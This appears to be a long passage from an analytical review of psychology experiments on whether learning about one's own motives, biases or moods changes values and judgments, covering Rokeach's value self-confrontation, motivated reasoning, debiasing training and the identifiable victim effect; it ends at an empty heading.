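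The full message raised equality by about 0.6 standard deviations, based on a standard deviation calculated from McLellan's test statistics. This is probably an overestimate, because equality had fallen by 0.56 places in that group between the first and second sessions, before anyone heard the message, and some of the later rise may have been a return to normal. Over the whole seven weeks, equality rose 0.96 places in that group and fell 0.13 in the control group, a difference of 1.1 places.

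McLellan concluded that feedback about students' own values is not crucial, since they know roughly what they value without writing it down. An earlier experiment he ran with Rokeach also found the message equally effective when students did not rank their own values. But in the 1974 results, leaving out the students' own rankings more than halved the gain in equality, the value they were supposedly neglecting. Seeing their own rankings may therefore matter more than McLellan allowed, although the difference between the two groups falls just short of conventional significance on a rough calculation from his figures.

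The rise in freedom is odd, because the message criticised students for caring too much about their own freedom. The way the experimenter presented the averages may explain it. The table ordered the values by their average rank, which put freedom second and equality tenth, but a typical student's ranking was less extreme. In the control group, the average rank of freedom was 5.75 and that of equality was 9.42. So a student who had ranked freedom sixth would have wrongly concluded from the table that her peers valued it far more than she did, and she could have raised it just to match them. The table gave her no reason to raise equality, since most students already ranked it about tenth.

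The rise in freedom's ranking thus looks largely like social comparison. Comparison alone can't explain it, because the control group and the students who got no interpretation saw the same table, and freedom rose by less than half a place in both groups over the following month. Students apparently had to hear someone comment on the table before they changed their rankings much. Students who ranked equality higher were moving away from the average student. They may have been moving towards the activists, whom the experimenter had presented as people who want freedom for everyone.

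The students who had to interpret the tables themselves wrote down their explanations, and McLellan classified each by whether it contrasted freedom for oneself with freedom for others. Of the 17 students who ranked both freedom and equality high, 12 drew this contrast. Of the 16 who ranked both low, only one did. McLellan calls this defensive and compares these students to patients who deny their symptoms more as the symptoms get worse. It might equally be that people who care about equality think of it more readily when looking for an explanation. The contrast also hardly applies to a student who ranks both values low, since she isn't putting her own freedom first.

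McLellan's data on dissatisfaction don't fit the theory well. At the end of the session, 34 percent of the students who had received the full message were dissatisfied with their ranking of equality, but so were 33 percent of those who had received the interpretation without the other students' rankings, and that group didn't change. Dissatisfied students did move equality further than satisfied ones, by 4.3 places compared with 1.6 in the group that received the full message. But these figures count moves in both directions, and it's not surprising that people who dislike an answer change it when asked again.

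### Promoting power instead of equality

*Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) describes a version of self-confrontation that could push people toward any type of value. In the first experiment, 175 students at Cardiff University ranked 16 values, and most of them then saw an invented ranking attributed to their fellow students. Its top four values served other people, the self, new experience or the established order, depending on the condition. A short text explained what the choice of those values showed about Cardiff students, and participants wrote their own explanation of why students would choose them. They then ranked 16 *different* values, so they couldn't copy the invented list.

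| Values promoted | Change in values of that kind | Change in opposite values |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | +2.34 | −2.60 |
| Power and success | +2.33 | −2.49 |
| Openness to change | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Tradition and order | +2.74 | −2.17 |

In the control group, which did a memory task, no set of values moved by more than a quarter of a place.

Among the students who moved the values of concern for others up, power and success dropped by 2.60, while the other two sets of values hardly moved. If the drop had been spread evenly, each of the three sets would have fallen by about 0.8. This pattern matches Schwartz's circle of values, which places concern for others opposite power and success, and suggests that the students were doing more than reordering labels.

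The second row is the problem for Rokeach's prediction. Students who thought their peers prized ambition and social power gave more weight to wealth and authority, and less to honesty and social justice. A defender of the theory could say that these students were also improving their self-image, by the standards they now believed their university held. But if any value becomes flattering once other people seem to hold it, the theory predicts little more than that people follow their peers.

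The comparison is limited because Maio and colleagues measured values only in the same session, when Waddell's message had also worked. Their participants also compared their values with other people's, but nobody told them that their own ranking exposed a selfish motive. The experiment shows that self-enhancing values can rise for a few minutes after social comparison. It did not test whether evidence of one's own selfishness could produce the same rise and make it last.

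### Changing values without exposing a motive

An openly persuasive message can have effects that outlast the session. In *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, Hollen (1972) gave students a written message arguing that "a world of beauty" deserved a higher place among their values. That value rose significantly compared with a control group that read nothing, and the gain had grown slightly when Hollen retested some of the students a month later. The students also became more favourable towards measures they thought would make the world more beautiful.

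McLellan argued that this was really self-confrontation. The message, an excerpt from a speech by a well-known social psychologist, mentioned that the public ranked beauty low and that young, educated people ranked it higher, so students may have noticed a gap between their values and their picture of themselves. But the message also gave reasons for valuing beauty and told students that people like them did so, and it did not require them to discover anything selfish about themselves. Hollen had expected it to work through social comparison, by showing students that their ranking differed from that of people who mattered to them.

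The method can also change behavior unrelated to selfishness. A preliminary study in *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss* (Schwartz and Inbar-Saban, 1988) found that people who had succeeded in losing weight valued wisdom more than happiness, unlike those who had failed. The researchers then randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to rank their own values and then hear about this difference, to join a group discussion, or to receive no treatment. Those who heard about the difference lost more weight over two months than either other group, and the loss persisted for another year.

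People can change their questionnaire answers just to please an experimenter, but they can't change their weight that way, so this is some of the best evidence that self-confrontation changes more than answers. The group discussion makes it unlikely that attention alone caused the weight loss. Schwartz and Inbar-Saban also found that participants came to value wisdom more relative to happiness during the two months, and suggest that this caused the weight loss. But the weight loss could have come first, since someone who has just dieted for eight weeks may well value wisdom more. The message also gave participants successful people to imitate, as well as information about themselves.

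Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, also left out the comparison with other people. In three experiments, 142 undergraduates did 30 minutes of exercises that emphasised either the importance of helping others or, for the control group, the flexibility of personality. The helping exercises combined self-persuasion, the wish to be consistent, and reminders of benevolence that worked without much thought. They increased the importance participants placed on benevolence in both the United States and Israel, and the Israeli participants also became more willing to volunteer. In the third experiment the change lasted at least four weeks. Arieli and colleagues conclude that values can be changed without invented feedback or information about what other people value.

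Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, reviewed 25 experiments published between 1998 and 2019 and concluded that researchers can induce value change. They summarised the results in words because the experiments differed so much in their aims, tasks and reporting, so there is no typical effect size to compare with Rokeach's. Seven of the experiments measured values only after the manipulation. Only two included a delayed test, one after four weeks and one after three months. More than half were designed only to increase concern for others, which self-esteem and social approval would push most people towards anyway.

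Eight of the experiments that Russo and colleagues reviewed tested the idea that values are unexamined truisms, which would explain why writing down reasons for a value can change it. Bardi and Goodwin note that writing down reasons doesn't change a value when people already have good arguments for it. Self-confrontation also makes people think about their values, so some of its effect could come from that thinking rather than from what the message says about their motives.

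### How much of the change is self-knowledge

We can't simply divide the effect among the parts of Rokeach's message, because in McLellan's experiment they worked only in combination. But we can use the evidence to rank them roughly by importance.

Experimenter expectations probably explain the least. The students who received the interpretation without anyone else's rankings heard how the experimenter thought they ought to rank freedom and equality, but a month later they had not changed their rankings to suit him. McLellan also describes an experiment by Rokeach and Raymond Cochrane in which students changed no more in a face-to-face session than in an anonymous group, although the wish to look good should have been stronger face to face. Rokeach later reported long-term value change when a computer gave the feedback, which at least removes the influence of the experimenter's tone of voice.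 McLellan's experimenters knew which groups he expected to change, so some influence remains possible.

Social comparison and persuasion explain more. Hollen's message combined them and changed a value for at least a month without accusing anyone of selfishness. In McLellan's experiment, students who did not see other people's rankings changed very little, even though the experimenter told them what their own ranking meant. Rokeach had contrasted his method with telling people about the values of others, so its failure without that information is a serious problem for his account. McLellan answers that students took their own ranking seriously only after using their peers' rankings to check that the labels meant something. His experiment can't distinguish that explanation from ordinary social influence.

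The best evidence that self-knowledge causes the change is that the same message in Grube's experiment affected people differently depending on how they saw themselves, and that students raised equality more when they had their own ranking in front of them. But Bardi and Goodwin report that in Rokeach's work, the amount of change did not depend on whether students thought the information was valid or accepted the interpretation as true of their own values. If students had changed because they learned something about themselves, those who accepted the interpretation should have changed more. Students may instead have been moved by the wish to be a certain kind of person, in which case one who thought "that isn't me" could still rank equality higher to make sure it wasn't.

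Her new ranking may not reflect a new value, either. Rokeach noted that many people found the ranking difficult and felt they had done it more or less at random. Someone who has always believed in equality, but ranked it twelfth because she was thinking about her own plans that afternoon, corrects a bad answer when she moves it to eighth. The later changes in attitudes and behaviour suggest that Rokeach's students did more than this, since correcting an answer wouldn't lead anyone to join the NAACP. But Rokeach's rankings don't show whether a student joined because the session reminded her of what she already believed, which would still be correction, or because she had come to care more about equality, which would be value revision.

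## Showing people their motivated reasoning

Rokeach confronted students with what they seemed to value, but people can also be shown how they came to believe something about the world. In motivated reasoning, people weigh evidence to reach the conclusion they want rather than the one the evidence best supports. The Italian teacher, for example, might read a report that immigrant pupils copy homework more often than native pupils, and look for flaws in its methods because she doesn't want it to be true. If someone pointed out that she had accepted a more pleasant report without checking its methods, she might reread the report on copying. She might also answer that a decent person ought to be critical of a report like the first.

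### Why people think they are objective

Emily Pronin and colleagues introduced the term "bias blind spot" in 2002 for people's tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves. Psychologist Carey Morewedge explains one cause in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. When people check their own decisions for bias, they look for a biased thought, such as having considered an applicant's race. They usually find none, because much of the bias is in intuitive reactions whose workings they can't observe. They can't see other people's thoughts, so they look at what others did instead, and may notice that a manager hired only white men.

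People might also just be flattering themselves when they tell a researcher that others are more biased. *Bias in bias recognition* describes a less direct method, in which participants predicted how they or other people would think, feel and act in particular situations. They still expected existing beliefs and social stigma to sway others but not themselves. People also don't seem to be hiding a bias they privately recognise. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which links to an interested party swayed people's judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said publicly.

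People can remain confident in their objectivity even after using an obviously biased procedure. In two experiments by Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues (2014), in *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies*, participants rated the artistic merit of 80 paintings from one to nine. Pacific Standard's *What, Me Biased?* reports that the first experiment included 74 Princeton students and the second 85 adults recruited online. Half the participants first pressed a button to see the artist's name. Half the paintings were credited to famous artists, usually the real ones, and the rest to names from a phone book.

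Participants who saw the names conceded that the method invited bias, and they rated the "famous" paintings higher. Those who saw no names rated the two sets the same. Yet the two groups considered their ratings equally objective. In the online experiment, the researchers warned people that a famous name could raise their ratings regardless of the painting's quality, and asked them beforehand how biased they expected to be. Afterwards, those who had used the names were more convinced of their objectivity than they had been at the start.

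This need not be vanity, because someone who gives a painting a 7 after seeing a famous name can't compare that with the rating she would have given without it. If the name added half a point, she notices only that she likes the painting. The researchers could detect the effect by comparing two groups, but no participant saw that comparison. Participants were warned that the method was biased, but each could still believe that she had allowed for the bias.

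Hansen and colleagues found the same pattern in another experiment, in which participants had more at stake. People took a test, learned that they had failed, and then assessed its quality. Those who concentrated on the test's weaknesses admitted that this strategy was relatively biased and gave biased assessments, but still claimed to be relatively objective.

Scientific American's *We're All Biased, but That Doesn't Keep Us from Making Valid Decisions* describes the view that people get comfort from their biases only if they are unaware of them. If that is right, a person who sees her own bias clearly should want to get rid of it.

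### Biases that people approve of

Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo doubted that people always want to be unbiased. In three studies reported in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (2020), they found that people think moral considerations can justify someone else in believing something the evidence doesn't support, such as that a friend is innocent of a crime. But people may excuse this in others and never admit to doing it themselves, so in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (2023), Cusimano and Lombrozo asked people about their own beliefs.

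They began with propositions that people might already believe. A first group of 122 people considered nine propositions, and a second group of 225 each considered five from a list of fifteen. The propositions ranged from "God exists" to "black holes exist", and the second list included "I have an implicit bias against minorities". Participants said whether they believed each one, how likely their evidence made it and how justified they felt. They also rated whether believing it would bring benefits such as making them a better friend or more useful to society.

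When participants thought their evidence favoured a proposition, they believed it 90 percent of the time. When they thought it did not, they believed it 17 percent of the time, but this rose to 43 percent for the fifth of beliefs they rated most morally valuable. They mostly felt justified in those cases, with an average rating of 4.92 out of 7. The prospect of an easier life or greater popularity had little effect on belief once the researchers took moral value into account. The cases in which evidence "did not favour" a proposition included those in which people thought the evidence was evenly balanced, which makes these findings less surprising than they sound.

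The second study created a bias in the laboratory, so that the researchers could check whether people noticed it. They used two real studies from the 1990s of how much restaurant customers in Houston tipped. The studies had similar methods, but one found that White customers tipped more than other customers and the other found no difference. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Each of 1,070 Americans read how one of the two studies was done.
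2. Half then read only what its researchers wanted to find out, and half read what they found.
3. Everyone rated the quality of the study on five seven-point scales, covering matters such as whether its customers were representative.
4. They said how far they agreed that it is disrespectful to use a person's race to form beliefs about their tipping.
5. The computer reminded them of that answer and asked how much it had influenced their evaluation, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a lot).
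6. They said whether it had influenced them too little, too much or the right amount.

People who knew only the aims of the study that found a racial difference rated its quality at 3.84. Those who knew its results rated it at 3.49, about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. Knowing the results made no difference to ratings of the other study (3.63 and 3.65). Prior knowledge doesn't explain the lower rating, because people in a pilot study guessed, on average, that Black customers tipped less, so the unwelcome result should have been easier to accept.

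Participants who had read the unwelcome result also said their concern about respect had influenced them more. They averaged 4.24, compared with 3.59 among people who knew only that study's aims and 3.40 among people who had read that there was no difference. Across the whole experiment, 74 percent said the concern had influenced them the right amount, and people who reported more influence were no more critical of it.

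Those differences between groups are the evidence that people recognise their bias. One person's answer reveals little, because participants whose ratings showed no bias still reported an influence of about 3.5, near the middle of the scale. The question also named the motive, so participants only had to rate how strong it had been. If people report a motive as soon as someone names it, the motive is barely hidden, although they may not have thought about it before.

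In a third study, 700 people read about the same research and said whether they believed it. Seventy percent accepted the finding of no racial difference, but only 53 percent accepted the finding of a difference. This time they also estimated how much a concern for respect had affected other participants. People who accepted the racial difference showed the usual blind spot, rating the influence at 3.6 points for themselves and 4.7 for others. Those who rejected it gave about 4.5 for both. Across the whole study, participants also rated themselves less prone than others to wishful thinking, and that gap was wider than the gap for respect. So people seem more willing to admit a bias when it reflects well on them.

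The fourth study showed that this happens on both sides of politics. Eight hundred people read about a Dutch study that measured 70 adolescents with gender dysphoria before they took puberty suppressants and again two years later. Half the participants learned that the adolescents' psychological functioning had improved, and the other half learned that their feelings of dysphoria had not improved. Beforehand, participants had rated two worries: that teenagers might receive such care and regret it, and that teenagers who needed it might never get it. Those more worried about regret were less likely to accept the first finding and more likely to accept the second, even after the researchers allowed for what each person had expected. People also tended to cite the worry that fitted their answer. Between 76 and 78 percent said they had given each worry the right weight.

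### What approval does to the evidence

Cusimano and Lombrozo conclude that telling people in such a dispute that their moral concerns had influenced them would do no good, since they "already know" this and think it right. The experiments didn't test that conclusion, because nobody told participants that they were biased or by how much. But the logic is sound, within limits. Evidence of a motive gives people reason to doubt a belief only if they think the motive shouldn't have influenced it. If the teacher says she was hard on the homework report because she owes her pupils the benefit of the doubt, proof that this was her reason confirms what she said.

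This is condoning, and whether she is making a mistake depends on how the motive works. One possibility is that she asks for more evidence when an error would do more harm. Suppose *p* is the probability that a claim is true, *A* is the harm of wrongly accepting it and *R* is the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting it does less expected harm when (1 − *p*) × *A* is smaller than *p* × *R*, or in other words when

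*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

Suppose someone thinks that wrongly accepting the claim that a treatment helps is twice as bad as wrongly rejecting it. She should accept the claim only if she is more than 67 percent sure. Someone who thinks wrongly rejecting it is twice as bad needs to be only more than 33 percent sure. Both could read the same study correctly, put the probability at 50 percent, and give different answers. This could explain some of the disagreement in the fourth study, because participants could say that they were withholding belief.

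The formula cannot excuse everything, though, because it covers when to accept a claim, not how probable the claim is. How disrespectful a result is has no bearing on whether the customers in a Houston restaurant were representative, yet participants in the second study gave lower ratings on a set of questions that were mostly of this kind. Cusimano and Lombrozo take no position on whether their participants reasoned badly, but they point out that some philosophers think people owe it to others not to draw conclusions about them from statistics on race.

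People can also approve of a motive while being wrong about how strong it is. A teacher who thinks she read the report slightly more critically might be surprised to learn that she would have rejected any report with that conclusion. Participants in these studies approved of an influence whose size they had estimated themselves.

### Warnings, exercises and training

Most negotiators would not defend a bias that costs them money, so negotiation is a better test of whether information alone leads people to correct a bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) studied "self-serving bias", here the tendency of each side in a lawsuit to expect a judgment in its own favour. They paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 claim over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same 27 pages and guessed what a real judge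 had awarded, with a reward for a close guess. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. The outcome counted towards their grades.

Only half the pairs read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and then had to list the weaknesses in theirs.

| | No exercise | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 17 of 26 | 22 of 23 |
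| Five-minute periods needed | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

After listing weaknesses, paired plaintiffs and defendants still differed widely in the award they expected from the judge, but the defendant was now as likely as the plaintiff to expect the larger award.

In an earlier study, Babcock and Loewenstein told disputants about the bias, but this changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. The disputants expected the other side to show the bias but seemed to think themselves immune. This comparison between a warning and an exercise spans two studies, and the exercise also began with a mild warning. Still, the difference in results makes sense. A plaintiff who hears that plaintiffs are overconfident can look for bias in her own thinking, find only good arguments, and conclude that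 the warning applies to someone else. If she has to write down that her witness was standing too far away to see, she has a new fact to consider. The exercise doesn't require her to admit to any motive or give her evidence that she has one.

Training can combine such exercises with personal feedback. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared a video of about 30 minutes with a computer game of about 60. One experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (testing an idea in ways that tend to confirm it) and the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation. The other covered three more biases, including anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their estimates towards it. The video explained each bias and how to counter it. The game led players into the biases, gave them feedback after each of its three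 levels on how biased they had been, and let them practise.

The game reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately afterwards and by at least 24 percent in tests 8 or 12 weeks later. The video reduced it by at least 19 percent both times. Feedback may explain part of the game's advantage, but the game also lasted twice as long, offered practice and taught rules of logic and statistics that the video left out. It is also hard to measure whether training reduces the blind spot, because people who have just learned that people underrate their own bias know what to say on the next questionnaire.

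A later field study by Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues provides better evidence that training changes decisions (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2019, *Training to reduce cognitive biases*). In the study, 290 graduate students were trained against confirmation bias either before or after they worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They didn't know that the case was a test. Those trained beforehand were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. The order of training depended on timetables rather than random assignment, so the two groups might have differed in other ways.

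People can also get help with a decision without learning anything about themselves. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial in which 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States faced four scenarios designed to trigger biases such as anchoring. Some received advice from an AI language model, which encouraged one group to reflect. The advice could reduce bias, depending on its design and the type of bias.

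Training people not to be misled by an irrelevant number probably works partly because few people would defend that error. These results give little reason to expect the same success with a bias that people are proud of.

### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

If people miss their own biases because they consult their thoughts, showing them their decisions as if someone else had made them might help. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) reports nine experiments that did this with an algorithm. Participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings. They saw relevant facts, such as star ratings, and an irrelevant one, such as a photograph that showed the driver's age and sex or a name that suggested the host's race. They then saw a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on them, and judged how much the irrelevant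 fact had influenced the ratings.

Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own, even when the ratings attributed to the algorithm were really theirs, and even when accurate judgments could earn them a bonus. General suspicion of algorithms doesn't explain this, because participants saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in the algorithm's, and they didn't think star ratings had influenced the algorithm more than themselves. The people most prone to the bias blind spot were also the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm.

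The final experiment let participants change their own ratings, which some of them believed came from an algorithm. Those participants were more likely to make corrections, and Boston University reports that the corrections made their ratings less biased.

It is less clear that they acknowledged their motive. Morewedge notes that people find bias in an algorithm less threatening than bias in themselves, and that they blame the algorithm even when it has learned from their own choices. A person could correct every rating believing that the software was prejudiced, without admitting to her own motive, and might make the same decisions next week. She would still have applied her own standard, that a host's race should not matter, to choices that were in fact hers. Rejecting a bias score, as described earlier, often stops people from doing even that.

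An algorithm can also add a bias of its own. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that working with a biased algorithm increased people's bias as much as working with an accurate one increased their accuracy. Yet participants said the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one.

### How unwelcome feedback fades

Even people who accept unwelcome feedback may not keep it in mind. Florian Zimmermann tested this in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020). Students took an intelligence test in groups of ten and then learned whether they had done better or worse than three randomly chosen members of their group. They estimated their chance of being in the top half, either soon after the feedback or a month later.

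At first, students took both good and bad news into account. A month later, the effect of good news on their estimates persisted, but much of the effect of bad news had gone. Students also remembered bad news less accurately. Larger payments for accuracy weakened this pattern, so some students could probably still recall the feedback when they had a reason to try.

The experiment gave people news about their ability, and news about a bias may be easier or harder to forget. If the results carry over to bias, a teacher who accepts that she marks unfairly may think herself fair again by the end of term, without disputing the evidence. Rokeach's unflattering message had effects for more than a year, but his students could respond to it at once by ranking equality higher, while a student who learns that she did worse than three others on an intelligence test has no similar way to respond.

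### From judgments to values

Most of these experiments measured beliefs and judgments, such as guesses about a judge or ratings of a driver. None measured people's values before and after they learned of a bias. Cusimano and Lombrozo came closest by asking people whether a motive had influenced them the right amount, a question about what they endorse.

Participants who adjusted the Airbnb ratings presumably already thought that race should not count, since otherwise they would have had no reason to change them. Seeing a bias they disapprove of thus seems to lead people to apply a value they already hold. If they approve of the bias, seeing it gives them no reason to give up the value behind it. We would not expect much value revision in either case.

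The most likely exception is a person who endorses two values that can conflict. Someone who rates a study lower out of respect for the people it describes may also think she should follow the evidence wherever it leads, and may never have noticed that she can't always do both. Cusimano and Lombrozo suggest trying to reduce motivated reasoning by affirming the value of impartiality, and in 2023 they knew of no study that had tried it. Their approach would change the value first in the hope that beliefs follow. To test whether evidence of a motive can change the value, researchers would have to tell participants how much a study's conclusion had lowered their rating of its methods, then ask them again whether that was the right amount.

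## Showing people what their feelings are doing

People defend some influences on their judgment once they see them, but few would defend a passing mood. If the Italian teacher marks an essay harshly because a week of rain has made her miserable, psychologists call her misery *incidental*, because something other than the essay caused it. If she marks it harshly because she is angry that it mocks another pupil, her anger is *integral*, because the essay caused it. Pointing out the rain gives her a reason to ignore her mood, but pointing out that the essay made her angry doesn't, because she may think that cruelty ought to make a teacher angry and that the mark should reflect it.

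### Blaming the weather

Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, tested whether people stop relying on an incidental mood once they notice its source. In the better-known of their two experiments, interviewers telephoned 84 people from a student directory in Illinois and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, recall that the sunny calls took place on the first two sunny days of spring, when students came out to play Frisbee for the first time in months. The rainy calls took place several days into a new spell of low cloud and rain. The interviewer pretended to be calling from out of town and began in one of three ways:

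1. With some people, he went straight to the questions about their lives.
2. With others, he first asked, as an aside, how the weather was "down there".
3. With the rest, he said that the study was about how the weather affects a person's mood.

When the interviewer didn't mention the weather, people called on sunny days rated their lives as more satisfying than people called on rainy days did. Mentioning the weather removed this difference by raising the ratings people gave on rainy days.

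Schwarz and Clore argue that people who judge something as complicated as their life implicitly ask themselves, "How do I feel about this?" and take their current feeling as the answer. The feeling seems relevant because it came to mind, unless something, such as a question about the rain, makes them doubt it. Moods are easy to misread because people seldom think about where a mood came from. An emotion such as anger is usually about something, so a woman who is furious with her landlord is less likely to mistake her anger for unhappiness with her life. She may make that mistake later, when the anger has faded into general irritation.

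According to a rival theory, bad moods lower people's judgments by bringing bad memories to mind. The other experiment deliberately favoured that theory by having 61 students write a detailed description of a happy or sad event in their lives. They wrote in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The experimenters told some students that the room had made others feel tense and depressed, some that it had made others feel elated, and the rest nothing. If sad memories lowered life satisfaction, blaming the room should have made little difference, because the students had just written about one. But students who could blame the room for their sadness rated their lives higher than sad students who had been told nothing about it. Sad students who expected the room to cheer them up rated their lives lower, as if they had reasoned that things must be bad if they felt low even there.

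In these experiments, people corrected a judgment without having to admit to a motive. A student who was asked about the weather may never have realised that it was affecting her answers. She also did not have to reconsider any value, because she presumably already thought that the weather should not influence what she said about her life.

In both experiments, only people in sad moods made the correction. Schwarz and Clore had expected this because they thought people look harder for an explanation when they feel bad. People may also not want to explain away a good mood, just as they don't question a flattering IAT result. Either way, a person who discounts only her bad moods will end up with too positive a view of her life.

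### Whether there was much to correct

Both experiments were small. Each had six groups, with about 14 people per group in the telephone study and about 10 in the laboratory study. With 14 people per group, two groups must differ by almost 0.8 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant, which would be a large effect for the weather to have.

Later evidence suggests that the effect is much smaller than that, if it exists. Replication Index reports that a major replication attempt by Yap and colleagues in 2017 did not reproduce the key finding. It also argues that people's ratings of life satisfaction are too reliable to depend heavily on their mood at the time. The weather may not even affect mood much. *The mysterious inefficacy of weather* (Yarkoni, 2015) describes a study of 10 million Facebook users in 100 American cities, in which rain reduced positive posts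 by only about 1 percent.

Defenders of the original study have pointed to differences in design. In a long survey, for example, people might mistake their mood for a reaction to earlier questions, so that it no longer affects their answer about life satisfaction. The research-methods blog Data Colada replies that the students in 1983 had also been out in the weather for hours before the phone call, and had presumably made many other judgments by then. Schwarz told Data Colada that the 1983 study was about misattribution, not about weather or life satisfaction. That is a fair account of its purpose, but researchers can't show that people correct for a mood unless the mood was already affecting their answers.

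The large datasets mostly cover ordinary days, so they don't rule out an effect of the first sunshine after a long Midwestern winter. It is also still plausible that people discount a feeling when they can see that it is irrelevant. Schwarz and Clore cite older work by Dolf Zillmann, in which physical arousal influenced people's unrelated judgments only when they were unaware of what had aroused them. But moods probably influence what people say about their lives much less than the 1983 experiments suggested, so people have less to correct.

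### Teaching donors about their sympathy

Sympathy for a starving child is harder to dismiss than a mood caused by rainy weather, because the child causes the sympathy. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) studied what happens when donors learn that they feel more sympathy for some people in need than for others. They focused on the "identifiable victim effect", the tendency to give more to one specific person than to a larger number of people known only as statistics.

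In the first of four studies, experimenters approached 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania and paid each five one-dollar bills to complete a survey about technology. Participants then read a letter inviting them to give some of the money to the charity Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave facts about hunger in Africa, including that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi. Participants put whatever they wanted to give in an envelope and sealed it.

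Half of them first read a short lesson. It explained that people react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics, and gave the example of "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and for whom the public sent over $700,000. The thousands of children who would die in car accidents in the coming year, it said, seldom cause such strong reactions. The average gifts were:

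| | Statistics | Rokia |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Lesson | $1.26 | $1.36 |

The lesson made people give almost equally to the two appeals by reducing gifts to Rokia. It didn't increase gifts in response to the statistics. Across both appeals, it lowered the average gift from $2.00 to $1.31.

Participants might have taken "more strongly" to mean "too strongly" and given less to please the researchers. To test this, the second study had all 99 participants read a lesson, but half read that people react *less* strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, and the four groups' average donations were between $1.00 and $1.43.

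The other two studies reduced gifts to Rokia without teaching anyone about the effect. In the third, with 159 people, gifts averaged $2.38 when the letter described only Rokia, $1.43 when it also included the statistics, and $1.14 when it gave only the statistics. In the fourth, 165 people first did a short exercise, either calculating things like how far an object travels in 360 seconds or describing their feelings about words such as "baby". Gifts to Rokia averaged $1.19 after the calculations and $2.34 after the descriptions of feelings. Gifts in response to the statistics averaged about $1.50 after either exercise.

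### A changed value or a discounted feeling

The lesson could have reduced gifts to Rokia in at least three ways. Donors might have revised their values and decided that one child's suffering should matter less to them. They might have felt less sympathy. Or they might have felt just as much sympathy but relied on it less when deciding what to give.

In the first study by Small and colleagues, participants decided on their gifts and then rated how upsetting the situation was, how sympathetic and how touched they felt, how much of a moral responsibility they had to help, and how appropriate it was to give. The last two questions come closer to values than the first three, which concern feelings. The lesson had no significant effect on any rating.

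This fits the third explanation best. So does the weaker correlation between ratings and gifts among people who read about Rokia with the lesson (.34) than among those who read about her without it (.55). But with only about 30 people in each group, that difference could easily have arisen by chance, and the study could also have missed a moderate drop in sympathy. Small and colleagues suggest that the lesson may have made people think their feelings were less relevant to the decision, as the question about the weather was meant to do.

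Unlike the rain, though, feelings about Rokia may be relevant to how much someone should give. The lesson shows a donor that she is inconsistent, but not which of her reactions is wrong. Small and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct amount to give, so someone who wants to value lives equally could respond to either appeal with the same gift, whether $2.83 or $1.30. The smaller gift also leaves her with more money, so some donors may have used the lesson as an excuse to give less. Others may have thought that a dollar or two would make no difference to millions of people.

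The arithmetic result also gives reason to doubt that insight into donors' motives changed what they valued. Solving problems about speed taught them nothing about their sympathy, yet it reduced gifts to Rokia about as much as the lesson had. A general shift to a more calculating frame of mind could explain both results. To find out whether the lesson changes a value, researchers could ask donors to divide a fixed sum between the two causes, so that they couldn't become more consistent by keeping the money. They could also ask, before and after the lesson, whether sympathy for one person *ought* to affect how much people give.

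However, the identifiable victim effect may be too small or unreliable to study in this way. If people don't give more to an identified victim in the first place, a lesson can't reduce the difference. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the research and classes it as failed. In that attempt, published in 2023 as *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman found that identifying the victim explained 0.0 percent of the variation in donations, with a 95 percent interval reaching only 0.3 percent, compared with 6 percent in the first American study.

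Maier and colleagues asked about hypothetical donations, and people may behave differently with real money. But Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that a review led by René Bekkers found that the effect had also failed to appear in field experiments. The effect may depend on circumstances such as mood. In two studies, Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people gave more to identified victims after an exercise that put them in a bad mood, but not after one that put them in a good mood. The claim that insight makes donors callous thus depends heavily on one small experiment, and the difference that the lesson removed in that experiment may have been a fluke.

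### Disgust and moral judgment

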